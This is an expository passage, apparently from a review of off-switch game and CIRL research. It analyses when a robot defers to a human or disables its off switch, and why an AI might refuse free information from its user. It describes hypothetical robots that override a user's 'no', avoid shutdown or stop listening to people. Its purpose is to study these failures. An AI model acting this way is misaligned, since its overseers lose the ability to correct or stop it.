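If ε is 2 percent, deferring is worth 39.68. Listening and then deciding is worth 40, the same as not listening. Rob still weakly values learning, as Good's theorem requires, but it won't defer. When Alice says no, Rob becomes about 84 percent sure that she doesn't want the hotel, but it would still book because booking loses only 5 if she dislikes the hotel and gains 45 if she likes it.

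The two thresholds coincide for a general reason. Deferring differs from acting only when the human says no, so acting is better exactly when the robot would still expect the action to be worth doing after a rejection. Similarly, switching off is better than deferring exactly when the robot would still expect the action to be harmful after an approval. A robot in the off-switch game therefore defers only if it would choose to follow either answer anyway, so its deference doesn't restrain it from doing what it thinks is best.

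How much human error a robot will tolerate varies greatly with the range of utilities it considers possible. In Russell's original example, where the utility runs from −40 to 60, booking is worth 10 and deferring is worth 18 − 26ε, where ε is the fraction of Alice's answers that are misleading. Rob therefore keeps deferring until about 31 percent of her answers are misleading. If the range is −1 to 99, he stops once about one answer in 10,000 is misleading. As Neth points out, at any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident robot won't defer.

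Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, set out the trade-off without assuming any particular distribution. They use five numbers. One is p⁺, the probability that the action is good, which also gives p⁻ = 1 − p⁺, the probability that it is bad. The others are e⁺ and e⁻, the action's average utility in each case, and r⁺ and r⁻, the probability that the human judges correctly in each case. Going by their proof (the theorem itself contains a misprint), acting beats deferring if

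p⁺(1 − r⁺)e⁺ + p⁻r⁻e⁻ > 0

The left-hand term is the expected loss from good actions she wrongly stops. The other term is negative, and its size is the expected harm from bad actions she rightly stops. Setting both r⁺ and r⁻ to 1 − ε gives Neth's example.

Wängberg and colleagues present this as a complete account for any kind of human error, but the five numbers are enough only if Alice's mistakes are unrelated to how much is at stake. Suppose that Alice answers at random when the hotel's utility is between −2 and 2, and is always right otherwise. In Neth's range of −10 to 90, she then gives a wrong answer 2 percent of the time. The formula with five numbers makes Rob exactly indifferent between deferring and acting on his own. But Alice's mistakes lose very little utility, because they happen only when little is at stake. Averaging over the actual utilities gives deferring a value of 40.48,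 nearly as much as with a perfect Alice.

So an error rate of 2 percent can remove the incentive to defer or barely reduce it, depending on when the errors occur. Neth's model fits garbled speech, which could spoil an important answer as easily as a trivial one. The noisily rational model is a better fit for hesitation between two similar hotels. Lies might be most common when a lot is at stake, which would weaken the incentive to defer more than either of the other kinds of error.

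Benavoli and colleagues prove that a human in their game has no incentive to lie, because the robot uses her answers to serve her. Their proof excludes one-off games in which random noise distorts her judgement. But the robot in Neth's example needs only to suspect that the human might be misleading it, and real people have reasons to lie that the game leaves out. Neth also doubts that designers could fix this by building a robot that ignores the possibility of lies. Such a robot would do badly at the many tasks that benefit from an accurate picture of human psychology, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

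### Should a robot obey someone who is mistaken?

One could reply that a robot which ignores a mistaken human is doing its job. For example, a self-driving car shouldn't stop on the motorway because a toddler pressed a button. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a supporting result by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues: when people aren't perfectly rational, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal orders. A robot with a good model of the person therefore shouldn't obey blindly.

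Neth accepts that Rob is being rational when it books the hotel without asking. If Rob's prior is reasonable, an outside observer would probably approve. But if Rob has a strange prior, the same reasoning leads it to ignore people who are right. Designers can't write down a reward function that captures what people want, and the off-switch game was supposed to help because a robot that always deferred would make this less dangerous. But when signals can mislead, whether the robot lets anyone switch it off depends on its prior over what people want, and Neth argues that the right prior is presumably just as hard to write down.

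This is a good objection to the guarantee, though the comparison between priors and reward functions is too strong. A designer has to get a reward function right, while a prior only has to leave enough doubt, given how often people err. The first hotel example tolerates an error rate of 31 percent, and many different priors would do about as well. But widening the prior to be safe makes the robot less useful, and somebody still has to judge how much doubt is enough.

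The prior also determines how serious the robot thinks a mistake would be. Neth borrows another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange, and imagines a robot that is quite confident in the plan and carries it out without asking. Suppose the robot is 99 percent sure that the plan is worth 45 and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it is worth −1,000. Acting is worth 34.55 and deferring is worth 44.55 − 54.55ε, so the robot asks first unless more than about 18 percent of people's answers are misleading. If answers are more reliable than that, a robot that acts without asking must not only be confident in the plan but also think that an orange sky wouldn't be very bad. Neth worries about such a prior because people could discover the error only after the sky had changed colour.

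Neth also considers the objection that failures of deference might be rare. Neth replies that one failure could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible, and that misleading signals are too common to assume that failures will be rare. A robot that almost always defers may be a good product, but its deference isn't guaranteed.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit of their model, in which the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If there were another source, the robot might have a reason to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself, so valuing information about preferences could lead it not to defer.

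### When the robot knows things the human doesn't

The discussion so far has assumed that the human knows what the action is worth to her. Often she won't, because the robot has read documents or checked code that she hasn't seen. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the game to cover this case. The human and the robot each make a private observation before they move. The rest of the game is unchanged, with a perfectly rational human, no penalty for asking and the same payoff for both players.

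In their File Deletion Game, a person wants help deleting files from her computer. The computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has some code for the job, which works on only one of the versions. "Legacy" code works on 1.0 and "modern" code works on 2.0, and only the assistant knows which kind it has. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it pays 0:

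| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. The person can't tell which kind of code it is. On version 1.0, approving is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she approves. The code runs only in the two version 2.0 cases, so the average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

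The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. The payoff for legacy code is then 3 or −1. When the code is modern, the person refuses on version 1.0, for a payoff of 0, and approves on version 2.0, for a payoff of 5. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues report that no other pair of policies does as well.

The person in this example reasons correctly but still makes wrong decisions. If the assistant asks about legacy code on version 1.0, she turns down something worth 3 to her, because as far as she knows it might crash the computer. Theorem 1 requires her to approve exactly the actions that are good for her, which even a rational person can do only if she knows enough to tell which actions those are. For the assistant, her ignorance has the same effect as the misleading signals in Neth's example, and deferring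 no longer dominates acting.

Garber and colleagues also show when the original result still holds. If the assistant's observation contains nothing useful that the human's doesn't, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant always defers. This is true even if the human is missing some information. The original off-switch game is a special case of this result. If instead the human's observation adds nothing to the assistant's, there is an optimal pair in which the assistant never defers. Between these two cases, each side knows something the other doesn't, as in the File Deletion Game.

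Giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In another variant of the game, Garber and colleagues use three equally likely operating systems (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0) and two kinds of code. Code A has payoffs of 1, −2 and 3 on the three systems, and code B has payoffs of −5, 3 and 3. If the human can see only the first digit of her version number, the assistant does best by asking every time. She approves only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1.

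If she can see the whole number, the assistant does best to run code A without asking and to ask only about code B. She then refuses code B on version 1.0 and approves it on the other two, which raises the average to 4/3. If the assistant kept asking about both, the average would be only 7/6. Because the assistant never asks about code A, she can infer that any question is about code B and use the full version number to decide whether to approve it.

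Enough communication can solve the problem. In the File Deletion Game, the assistant needs to say only "legacy" or "modern". The person then knows everything relevant and can make every decision herself, which raises the average payoff to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, there is an optimal pair of policies in which it always defers. But they also prove that in some games, letting the assistant send more messages, though not enough to share everything, makes it defer less often. An advanced AI may observe far more than it could explain to a person, so limited communication is the more realistic case.

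The assistant in these games acts without asking only when that is best for the human on average. Garber and colleagues argue that this still matters because the payoff in a model may leave out some of what she cares about, and an assistant that avoids shutdown to maximise an incomplete payoff could do real harm. In the File Deletion Game, half of the legacy code that the assistant runs without asking fails on her computer. If she also cared about deciding for herself what runs there, the payoff table would not include that.

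## Could a rational agent refuse free information?

If the conditions of Good's theorem hold, even a robot that would overrule a person's "no" loses nothing by hearing it first. Two of those conditions concern the robot itself, which must maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update by conditionalization. Philosophers have found agents that break one of these two conditions for seemingly sensible reasons and therefore turn down free, relevant evidence. This preference for choosing without free evidence is called information aversion, and it is the basis of Neth's doubt that AI agents will always value learning.

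### Extra weight for the worst case

In expected utility theory, an agent can be cautious only by valuing outcomes differently. Someone who would rather have a sure $5 than a coin toss for $10 must get less out of the second $5 than out of the first. Many philosophers and economists think people can be sensibly cautious in another way too. The best-known evidence is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, give a version with a hundred lottery tickets, one of which the chooser will hold:

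| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Lottery B | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Lottery C | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Lottery D | $0 | $2,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A is completely safe. They also prefer D to C, because neither is safe and D can pay more. An agent that maximises expected utility can't have both preferences, however it values money. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so they shouldn't affect either choice. The other tickets offer the same choice in both comparisons.

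The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory that allows both preferences, most fully in the book *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Risk-weighted expected utility starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvements one at a time. If the outcomes have utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ, the value of the act is

u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

where pᵢ is the probability of getting at least uᵢ. The function r describes the agent's attitude to risk. It rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, and if r(p) = p the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements count for less than their probabilities and the worst outcome counts for more. The coin toss for $10 is then worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, even to someone who values every dollar equally. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, describes the same idea one outcome at a time: an outcome's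 weight depends both on its own probability and on the probability of getting something strictly better.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −30 to its user. Doing nothing is worth 0. The robot can ask her first, for free, and her answer is right 90 percent of the time.

If the robot maximises expected utility, it should ask. It will hear "yes" half the time, and the action is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6. After a "no" it will do nothing. Asking is therefore worth 3, while the best it can do without asking is 0.

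A risk-weighted robot with r(p) = p² would also act on a "yes", because it would then value the action at −30 + 0.9² × 40 = 2.4. It can foresee this. Before it asks, it sees three ways that asking could turn out: −30 with probability 0.05, 0 with probability 0.5, and 10 with probability 0.45. It values that gamble at

−30 + 0.95² × 30 + 0.45² × 10 = −0.9

This is less than 0, so the robot prefers to not ask and do nothing. It would accept a loss of up to 0.9 to avoid hearing her answer.

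Before it asks, the robot judges that a "yes" would not justify acting, but after hearing a "yes" it judges that acting is justified. Because the loss is three times the gain, acting is worthwhile only if the good outcome has more than three times the weight of the bad one. After a "yes", the weights are 0.81 and 0.19, a ratio of more than four to one. Before the robot asks, they are 0.2025 and 0.0975, or about two to one, because squaring nearly doubles the weight of a 5 percent chance of disaster and cuts the weight of a 45 percent chance of success by more than half.

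The lottery tickets produce the same disagreement. With r(p) = p² and a utility of 1 per dollar, lottery A is worth 1,000 and lottery B is worth 990.1. But if the chooser learned that her ticket was between 1 and 11, B would be worth about 1,653 and she would switch to it. If she learned that it was between 12 and 100, the lotteries would pay the same. Finding out therefore amounts to taking B, so she would rather not know. Campbell-Moore and Salow explain that every theory that permits the Allais preferences leads to a refusal like this if the chooser predicts her own later choices and plans around them.

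Buchak's explanation, which Campbell-Moore and Salow adopt, is that evidence relevant enough to change a decision can nearly always change it for the worse. The chance of a better decision always makes up for this risk for an expected-utility maximiser, but it may not for a cautious agent. The robot example fits this explanation, since the robot would value asking at 0.5² × 10 = 2.5 if the user's answers were never wrong.

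The robot's aversion to asking also disappears when her answers are less than about 86.6 percent reliable, because it wouldn't act even on a "yes", so asking could do no harm. Above about 92.7 percent, it wants to ask. It refuses only between those two thresholds, where a "yes" is reliable enough to make it act but not enough to reassure it.

Caution can also make a robot more willing to ask. Suppose the robot is 90 percent sure that the action is good and would go ahead without asking, so her answer can change what it does only by stopping it. Asking raises the expected utility from 6 to 7.8, a gain of 1.8. The risk-weighted value rises by about twice as much, from 2.4 to about 6. In general, when an action has one good and one bad outcome and r(p) = p², a risk-weighted robot prefers asking to acting without asking whenever an ordinary robot does. This is because asking gives up some chance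 of the good outcome to reduce the chance of the bad one, and the risk-weighted robot gives the bad outcome more weight.

So in the off-switch game, this kind of caution makes a robot more likely to stay off without asking, but not to act without asking. Staying off is the safer way to fail, at least when doing nothing is safe, which it isn't for a robot that monitors a hospital patient.

A robot could also make a plan in advance and stick to it. Campbell-Moore and Salow note that such "resolute" agents never lose by looking at evidence, though the result is somewhat trivial. In the example above, the robot would prefer the plan of asking the user and then doing nothing, whatever she said.

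Buchak suggested that refusing evidence might serve an agent's goals and still be bad inquiry, so the agent's interest in the truth could give it a duty to look anyway. A CIRL robot has no such interest, since it gains from learning only through better decisions, but designers could give it one.

Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that this wouldn't help if the agent is as cautious about accuracy as about everything else. They consider an agent that is 65 percent confident in a proposition and can look at evidence that is equally likely to raise its confidence to 70 percent or lower it to 60 percent. They measure accuracy with a score suited to r(p) = p², which is the negative of the squared error divided by the agent's confidence in the likelier side. The risk-weighted value of this score is about −0.455 without the evidence and −0.470 with it, so an agent this cautious would prefer not to look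 even if it cared only about accuracy. Campbell-Moore and Salow leave open whether this shows that such caution is irrational or that avoiding evidence can be good inquiry.

### Probabilities that aren't exact

A robot that knows very little about a question may have no good reason to pick one probability over another. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, represent such an agent by a set of probability functions. They compare the set to a committee that has to make decisions together and whose members each have exact probabilities. Every member conditionalizes on new evidence.

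Suppose the robot can take a bet on a fair coin that pays 12 for heads and −10 for tails. All the committee's members agree that heads has probability 1/2, so the bet has an expected value of 1. Before deciding, the robot can find out for free whether the coin "matches" an unrelated proposition M. They match if the coin landed heads and M is true, or it landed tails and M is false. The committee knows almost nothing about M, and its members give it probabilities ranging from 0.1 to 0.9.

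If the robot learns that they match, the coin landed heads exactly if M is true. Each member's probability for heads therefore becomes the same as that member's probability for M, which could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. If the robot learns that they don't match, the coin landed heads exactly if M is false, and the probabilities for heads again run from 0.1 to 0.9. Philosophers call this dilation: the committee started with an exact probability and has a wide range of them whatever it learns. The value of the bet now lies anywhere between

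0.1 × 12 − 0.9 × 10 = −7.8 and 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 10 = 9.8

What the robot does next depends on its decision rule. One well-known rule is to choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Under this rule, the robot would turn the bet down after looking, because −7.8 is less than 0. Before looking, it values the bet at 1. A robot that foresees this will refuse to look, and will give up any amount of utility less than 1 to avoid looking. Bradley and Steele get the same result with marbles from two urns of unknown composition, and they credit similar examples to earlier writers, including Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld in 2008.

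Signals from people can have the same structure. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 12 or −10 to a user, who answers by nodding or shaking her head. The robot has almost no idea whether she grew up somewhere that a nod means yes. If she nods, the robot learns only that she either wants the action and nods for yes, or doesn't want it and nods for no. A robot that uses the worst-case rule will act without looking at her answer. This refusal is more worrying than that of the risk-weighted robot, which at least did nothing.

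The worst-case robot refuses her nod only because it can't tell what the nod means. If it could see her answer and also learn what her nods mean, it would value the two facts together at 6, because it would act only in the half of cases where the action is worth 12.

The committee refuses to look even though Good's theorem applies to every member. A member who gives M a probability of 0.9 would like to look and then take the bet only if the coin matches, which is worth 0.5 × 9.8 = 4.9. A member who gives M a probability of 0.1 would like to look and then take the bet only if the coin doesn't match, and also expects 4.9. But Bradley and Steele point out that no member controls what the committee does later. Under the worst-case rule, the committee will decline the bet whether or not the coin matches, so looking is worth 0 and every member would rather take the bet now.

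Bradley and Steele favour a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if every member ranks some other option above it. After looking, the members disagree about the bet, so the robot may accept or decline it. For the member who gives M a probability of 0.9, looking could be worth anything from −3.9 to 4.9, depending on what the committee does. Not looking is worth 1, which falls inside that range, so the rule permits both looking and not looking.

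They prove that looking is always permissible under this rule. After looking, the committee might follow any member's preferred plan for using the evidence. By Good's theorem, that member thinks following the plan is at least as good as choosing now. So no member can rank choosing now above everything that looking might lead to.

Paying to avoid the evidence is sometimes permissible too, and Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for agents with imprecise probabilities does better. That may be an acceptable standard for rational people, but CIRL's proponents need a stronger one, because this one lets a robot choose whether to look at what humans tell it.

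The worst-case robot and the risk-weighted robot both break the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which says that an agent that prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it when both have the same chance of being replaced by some third result. The risk-weighted robot prefers acting after a "yes" (2.4) to doing nothing (0). If each option has an even chance of being replaced by a "no", after which the robot gets 0, its preference reverses, with acting now valued at −0.9 and doing nothing at 0. Bradley and Steele show how any reversal like this leads an agent that plans around its later choices to accept a loss to avoid evidence. Their own rule keeps independence but drops the requirement that an agent can rank all its options.

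### Doubting one's own updating

*Rational Aversion to Information* (Neth 2023) shows that an agent that follows expected utility theory and has exact probabilities can still have to refuse free evidence if it isn't certain how it will update.

In his simplest example, Ann knows that someone will toss a fair coin twice. She can bet on the second toss, winning $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong, or she can decline. She can also find out how the first toss lands before she decides. The result shouldn't affect her choice, but Ann thinks there is some probability ε that she'll commit the gambler's fallacy and become confident that the second toss will go the other way. She would then take a bet with an expected value of −$0.50. Looking costs her ε/2 dollars on average and can't help her, so she should refuse. This is true even if she wouldn't actually commit the fallacy, as long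 as she thinks she might.

In another example, the coin may be biased, so the first toss tells Ann something useful. If it lands heads, she should become two-thirds confident of heads on the second toss, and take a modest bet worth 1/3 to her. If she overreacts, she will take a reckless bet worth −2. Neth calculates that she should refuse to look if the probability of overreacting is more than 1/7. (He has her overreact to a confidence of 0.9, at which the two bets look equally good to her, so strictly she has to overreact slightly more than that.)

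The coffee-or-tea robot shows that the value of asking depends heavily on what the agent already believes. Suppose the robot is 95 percent sure that the user wants coffee, and her answers are 90 percent reliable. It will hear "tea" with probability 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14. Even then, coffee is still about 68 percent likely, so the robot should make coffee whatever she says. If it overreacts to "tea" and makes tea, it loses 0.095 − 0.045 = 0.05 on average across all mornings, including those when she says "coffee". If the robot has a probability δ of overreacting, asking lowers its expected payoff by 0.05δ and gains nothing, so it will refuse to ask if it has any doubt that it would respond correctly.

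Now suppose that the robot is only 70 percent sure of coffee, so that asking would raise its expected utility from 0.7 to 0.9. Imagine an especially bad fault, which makes it do the opposite of what the answer supports with probability δ. Asking is then worth

0.9 × (1 − δ) + 0.1 × δ = 0.9 − 0.8δ

This is at least 0.7 as long as δ is no more than 0.25, so the robot should ask even if it expects to get things backwards on a quarter of all mornings. When a robot has a lot to learn from its user, asking becomes unattractive only if the robot expects a high error rate.

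Neth also proves that for any agent that gives some probability to not conditionalizing, there is some set of options for which it should refuse free evidence. The proof assumes that the agent's errors don't correlate with which action is best, and it constructs a bet that the agent will accept only if it makes the error. Suppose the evidence should leave the agent 68 percent confident of winning, but it thinks it might end up at 70 percent. A bet that wins 31 or loses 69 is worth taking only above 69 percent. The agent currently judges that the bet would be worth −1 given that evidence, but after the error it would value the bet at 1.

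In the same example, winning and losing differ by 100 points, so an error of two percentage points can do at most 2 points of harm. The theorem proves that a harmful choice exists for every self-doubting agent, but a particular robot may never face one in its work. A small error could still matter a great deal if the action is irreversible and the stakes are enormous.

People often seem to reason as Ann does. Neth suggests that this is why some patients refuse tests that might lead them to worry about random fluctuations, and why teachers grade papers without looking at the names. He also thinks it can be sensible to stop listening to a manipulative person, even if everything the person says is true. A robot that suspects a user of manipulating it would have a similar reason to stop listening, which would be a problem for a design that relies on the robot listening to people.

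### Is conditionalization too hard to compute?

Neth gives two reasons to think that AI agents will doubt their own updating. The agents are physical systems, so their updating mechanisms can go wrong, and an advanced agent would presumably know this. They may also be unable to do the calculations that updating requires.

A Bayesian network represents a set of variables and how they depend on one another. Updating one exactly can require adding up the probabilities of a huge number of combinations, and just thirty yes-or-no variables have more than a billion. Neth cites Gregory Cooper's 1990 proof that exact updating in these networks is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in a large class that includes the travelling salesperson problem. Most computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can solve every problem in that class. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in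 1993 that even approximating the right answer is NP-hard. If the variables can take continuous values, no computer program can perform conditionalization in every case, however long it runs.

If that widely held belief is true, these results rule out an efficient method that works for every network, but they don't show that updating is hard in any particular network. The coffee robot needs only a few multiplications, and the robot in the original paperclip game only has to narrow down the range of θ. An assistant with an astronomical number of possible goals, like the one Laidlaw and colleagues trained in Minecraft, can't check them one by one, so it has to approximate.

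A hard calculation doesn't by itself make an agent averse to information either, because Good's theorem depends on how the agent expects to update. A robot that approximates badly will still value asking if it is certain that it conditionalizes, although its user may be worse off as a result. Even a robot that updates perfectly may refuse to ask if it doubts that it will update correctly.

An error gives the robot a reason to refuse information only if it might push the robot into a worse choice than it would have made without asking. Suppose the coffee robot is 70 percent sure that the person wants coffee, and it sometimes runs out of time before it has processed the answer. If it then keeps its old probabilities, it makes coffee, as it would have done without asking. However often this happens, it can't make asking worse than not asking. Designers can therefore reduce the problem by making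 the robot fall back on its previous beliefs when a calculation fails.

Neth is right that the theorem needs certainty, so approximation isn't enough. The hardness results give good reason to expect errors in complicated problems, but they don't show that AI agents will avoid learning, because they leave open the size and direction of those errors.

### Evidence that overlaps, and choices that carry news

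Good's theorem also assumes that the pieces of evidence an agent might receive don't overlap. A small example shows how overlap can do harm. A user is equally likely to point at the top, middle or bottom shelf. The robot can reach only the middle shelf, and fetching a box from it is worth 3 if she wants that box and −2 if she doesn't. The robot's camera is too blurry to distinguish neighbouring shelves, so it can only rule out a shelf two places away from the one she points at.

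Without looking, the robot gives the middle shelf a probability of 1/3 and does nothing. If she points at the top shelf, the robot rules out the bottom one, which raises the middle shelf's probability to 1/2, so it fetches the box. It does the same if she points at the bottom shelf. If she points at the middle shelf, it can't rule anything out and does nothing. So the robot fetches the box only when she doesn't want it. Looking is worth −4/3, so the robot should keep its camera off.

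A robot that could tell exactly what it had learned would avoid this mistake. It would notice that it had ruled out only the bottom shelf and infer that she must be pointing at the top. Software may be better placed than people to reason this way, since a camera can store an exact record of its input, and different records don't overlap. But a robot will have to approximate the calculation needed to draw the right conclusion from millions of pixels.

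The theorem can also fail if the state of the world merely correlates with the agent's choice. Neth notes that this is a problem under both evidential and causal decision theory. Suppose a robot has found that it tends to ask questions on days when its user is unhappy. Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges an action partly by what it indicates about the world. The robot might therefore refuse to ask because asking would be evidence that she is unhappy, even though its questions don't upset her.

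### Does anyone have to build such agents?

CIRL's proponents can answer that designers should build agents that maximise expected utility with exact probabilities. A referee suggested this to Neth, reasoning that if alternative decision theories are dangerous, perhaps nobody should use them in AI. Neth grants that this is reasonable but thinks it has a drawback, because many people are sensitive to risk and to unknown probabilities and might want their AI systems to have the same attitudes.

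The reply is fairly strong against risk-weighting. Ahmed writes in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that Buchak accepts that maximising expected utility is sufficient for rational preferences, and denies only that it is necessary. So on her view, designers who leave out risk-weighting haven't built an irrational machine. And a user who dislikes gambles may want a cautious assistant without wanting one that avoids her answers. Designers could add a rule that makes a cautious robot ask anyway, though CIRL was supposed to make such rules unnecessary.

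Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs both argue that only expected-utility maximisers are rational, which would mean that risk-weighted agents aren't. Buchak defends risk-weighted agents against them in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. Pettigrew also argues that expected utility theory can represent the preferences of Buchak's agents. Even if he's right, this wouldn't restore the guarantee, because a robot that would give up 0.9 to avoid an answer will still do so however we describe its preferences.

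Critics have also used information aversion as an argument against rivals to expected utility theory. They argue that getting free information before acting seems like common sense, so a theory that implies you should refuse it must be wrong. Neth reports that Buchak herself considers this a serious drawback of her theory. But he points out that expected utility theory has the same implication for anyone who doubts her own updating, which makes the objection much weaker.

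Designers may not be able to choose an agent's decision rule anyway. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer architecture of current language models obviously corresponds to a rule like maximising expected utility. Developers who train a system by rewarding good results may not know what rule it follows, if it follows one at all.

Self-doubt is harder to remove than risk-weighting, even for designers who have full control. If they made the robot certain that it will always conditionalize, it could never learn otherwise, because an agent that updates by conditionalization can't come to believe something it gives a probability of zero. The robot couldn't take seriously an engineer's later warning that its learning code had a bug, which would be a strange feature in a machine meant to learn from people.

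A better approach is to require trust instead of certainty. Skyrms showed that Good's theorem holds even if the robot doesn't conditionalize, as long as it trusts the opinions it will have later. When the robot has only two options, its expected gain from asking is the probability that it will switch, multiplied by how much better it now expects the new option to be if it switches. So asking is worthwhile exactly when the robot expects its switches to be improvements on average.

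This holds for the faulty coffee robot. If it is 70 percent sure of coffee and acts backwards with probability δ, it switches to tea correctly with probability 0.27 − 0.24δ and wrongly with probability 0.07 + 0.56δ. The difference is 0.2 − 0.8δ, which is positive until δ reaches 25 percent, the same threshold as before. The robot that is 95 percent sure of coffee switches only when it overreacts, so it expects each switch to be more likely wrong than right and prefers not to ask.

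Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved a general version in 2021. An agent prefers to make every possible decision with its later opinions if and only if it trusts those opinions. Trust here means that its present estimate of any quantity, given that its later estimate will be at least x, is also at least x. An agent that lacks this trust for some quantities can still have good reason to ask in the situations it actually meets.

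This is easier to achieve than certainty about conditionalization, partly because a robot can check its own record. If it switched to tea after hearing the user's answer on fifty mornings, and tea was right on forty of them, it has good reason to ask her again tomorrow.

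## What if learning from people is not free?

Even a robot that trusts its own updating may have good reason not to ask its user a question, because she might be busy. Good's theorem assumes that gathering evidence uses no resources and changes nothing else. Most real questions take people time to answer, and some also change what the person wants.

If learning from people takes time or other resources, the robot can account for this fairly easily by subtracting their value from the expected gain. Side effects are harder to handle, because a robot that can change people's preferences may gain more by changing them than by learning them.

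### The price of a question

An agent should keep asking questions only while it expects the benefit of further answers to outweigh the time, attention or delay involved. In the coffee-or-tea example, suppose the user's answers are 90 percent reliable, their errors are independent, and each question reduces her utility by 0.02. The right drink is still worth 1, so she would accept one extra wrong drink every fifty mornings to avoid a daily question.

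A robot that doesn't know which drink she wants starts at 50 percent confidence. One answer raises its confidence to 90 percent, and a second answer that agrees raises it to about 98.8 percent. It should then stop asking, because even a perfectly reliable answer could add only about 0.012 to its chance of being right, which is less than the penalty for asking.

At 90 percent it should keep going. If it asks until one drink is two answers ahead, it will need 1.44 more questions on average. These cost about 0.029 and raise its chance of being right by about 0.088. The number of questions therefore falls as the robot's initial confidence rises:

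| Confidence at the start | Average number of questions |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.44 |
| 90% | 1.44 |
| 98.8% | 0 |

The robot also asks fewer questions when each one costs more. At 0.07 per question, the 1.44 extra questions would cost about 0.10, which is more than the robot would gain from them, so it makes the drink as soon as it is 90 percent sure.

The robot has to plan more than one question ahead to get this right. At 90 percent, the next answer is worth nothing by itself, since at worst it takes the robot back to 50 percent, where both drinks are equally good choices.

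In the off-switch game, a penalty for deferring can remove the incentive to defer, even if the human is never wrong. In the two versions of the hotel example that Neth discusses, deferring raises the expected payoff by 8 when Rob is 60 percent sure that Alice wants the hotel, but by only 0.5 when he is 90 percent sure. If interrupting Alice lowers the payoff by 1, Rob should ask in the first case and book without asking in the second.

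The same penalty for asking wouldn't stop a robot from asking about the plan that might turn the sky orange, because a 1 percent chance of avoiding a loss of 1,000 is worth 10. So a small penalty mainly stops the robot from asking about small matters, as long as it can tell which matters are small.

### Why asking less can be what the human wants

CIRL doesn't need a separate rule to limit questions. The robot shares the human's reward, so time she wastes answering questions lowers the robot's reward too. If the robot's beliefs are accurate, it will ask when she would want it to, and only then. For example, a person who doesn't much mind which drink she gets may prefer an assistant that sometimes guesses wrong to one that asks every morning.

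How much she dislikes interruptions is itself one of her preferences, so the robot has to learn that as well. If it overestimates how much she minds them, the error could be hard to correct, because the robot will ask few questions and have few chances to find out that it is wrong.

The time and effort that learning takes also affect where the robot looks for information. If asking a person questions takes up her time and reading her past orders takes almost no effort, the robot has a reason to read the orders first. It can then rarely speak to her even if it puts a high value on information about her preferences.

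*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) applies similar reasoning to robot navigation. A neural network predicts how well the robot will do alone and with human help, and the robot learns to request help only when it is likely to be useful. The uncertainty is about the robot's situation and the value of help, so a robot can weigh the downside of asking even when it has no doubt about its goal.

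### Learning while helping

A robot can also learn without interrupting anyone, by starting work and watching what the person does. The common alternative is two-phase reward learning, in which a system first learns what someone wants and then acts on it. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) compared this with assistance, in which the system learns while it acts. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) credits Shah and colleagues with pointing out that an assistant can then reduce its uncertainty where that matters for its decisions.

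In the sandwich-or-soup example from Malik and colleagues, the robot learns which meal the human wants while doing something useful. The sandwich takes two units of bread and one of meat, and the soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. Both recipes need meat, so the robot can prepare that first. If the human then reaches for bread, the robot prepares more bread, and if she reaches for tomatoes, it prepares more tomatoes.

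Shah and colleagues also showed that if the human's policy is fixed, finding the best assistant for her is an ordinary single-agent POMDP. Laidlaw and colleagues used this result to build AssistanceZero, their Minecraft assistant. Only the human can see a plan of the house she wants. Both gain 1 point for every correct block that either of them places or removes, and lose 1 for every mistake. The assistant can move, place blocks, break blocks or do nothing. It can't ask questions, so it has to learn from what she builds.

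The researchers first trained an assistant with a simulated human, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant built almost none of the house, and only about 7 percent even after they changed its rewards and training. They think it learned to build very little because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. The game gave the assistant an incentive to learn about the house, but PPO didn't produce the behaviour that the incentive favoured.

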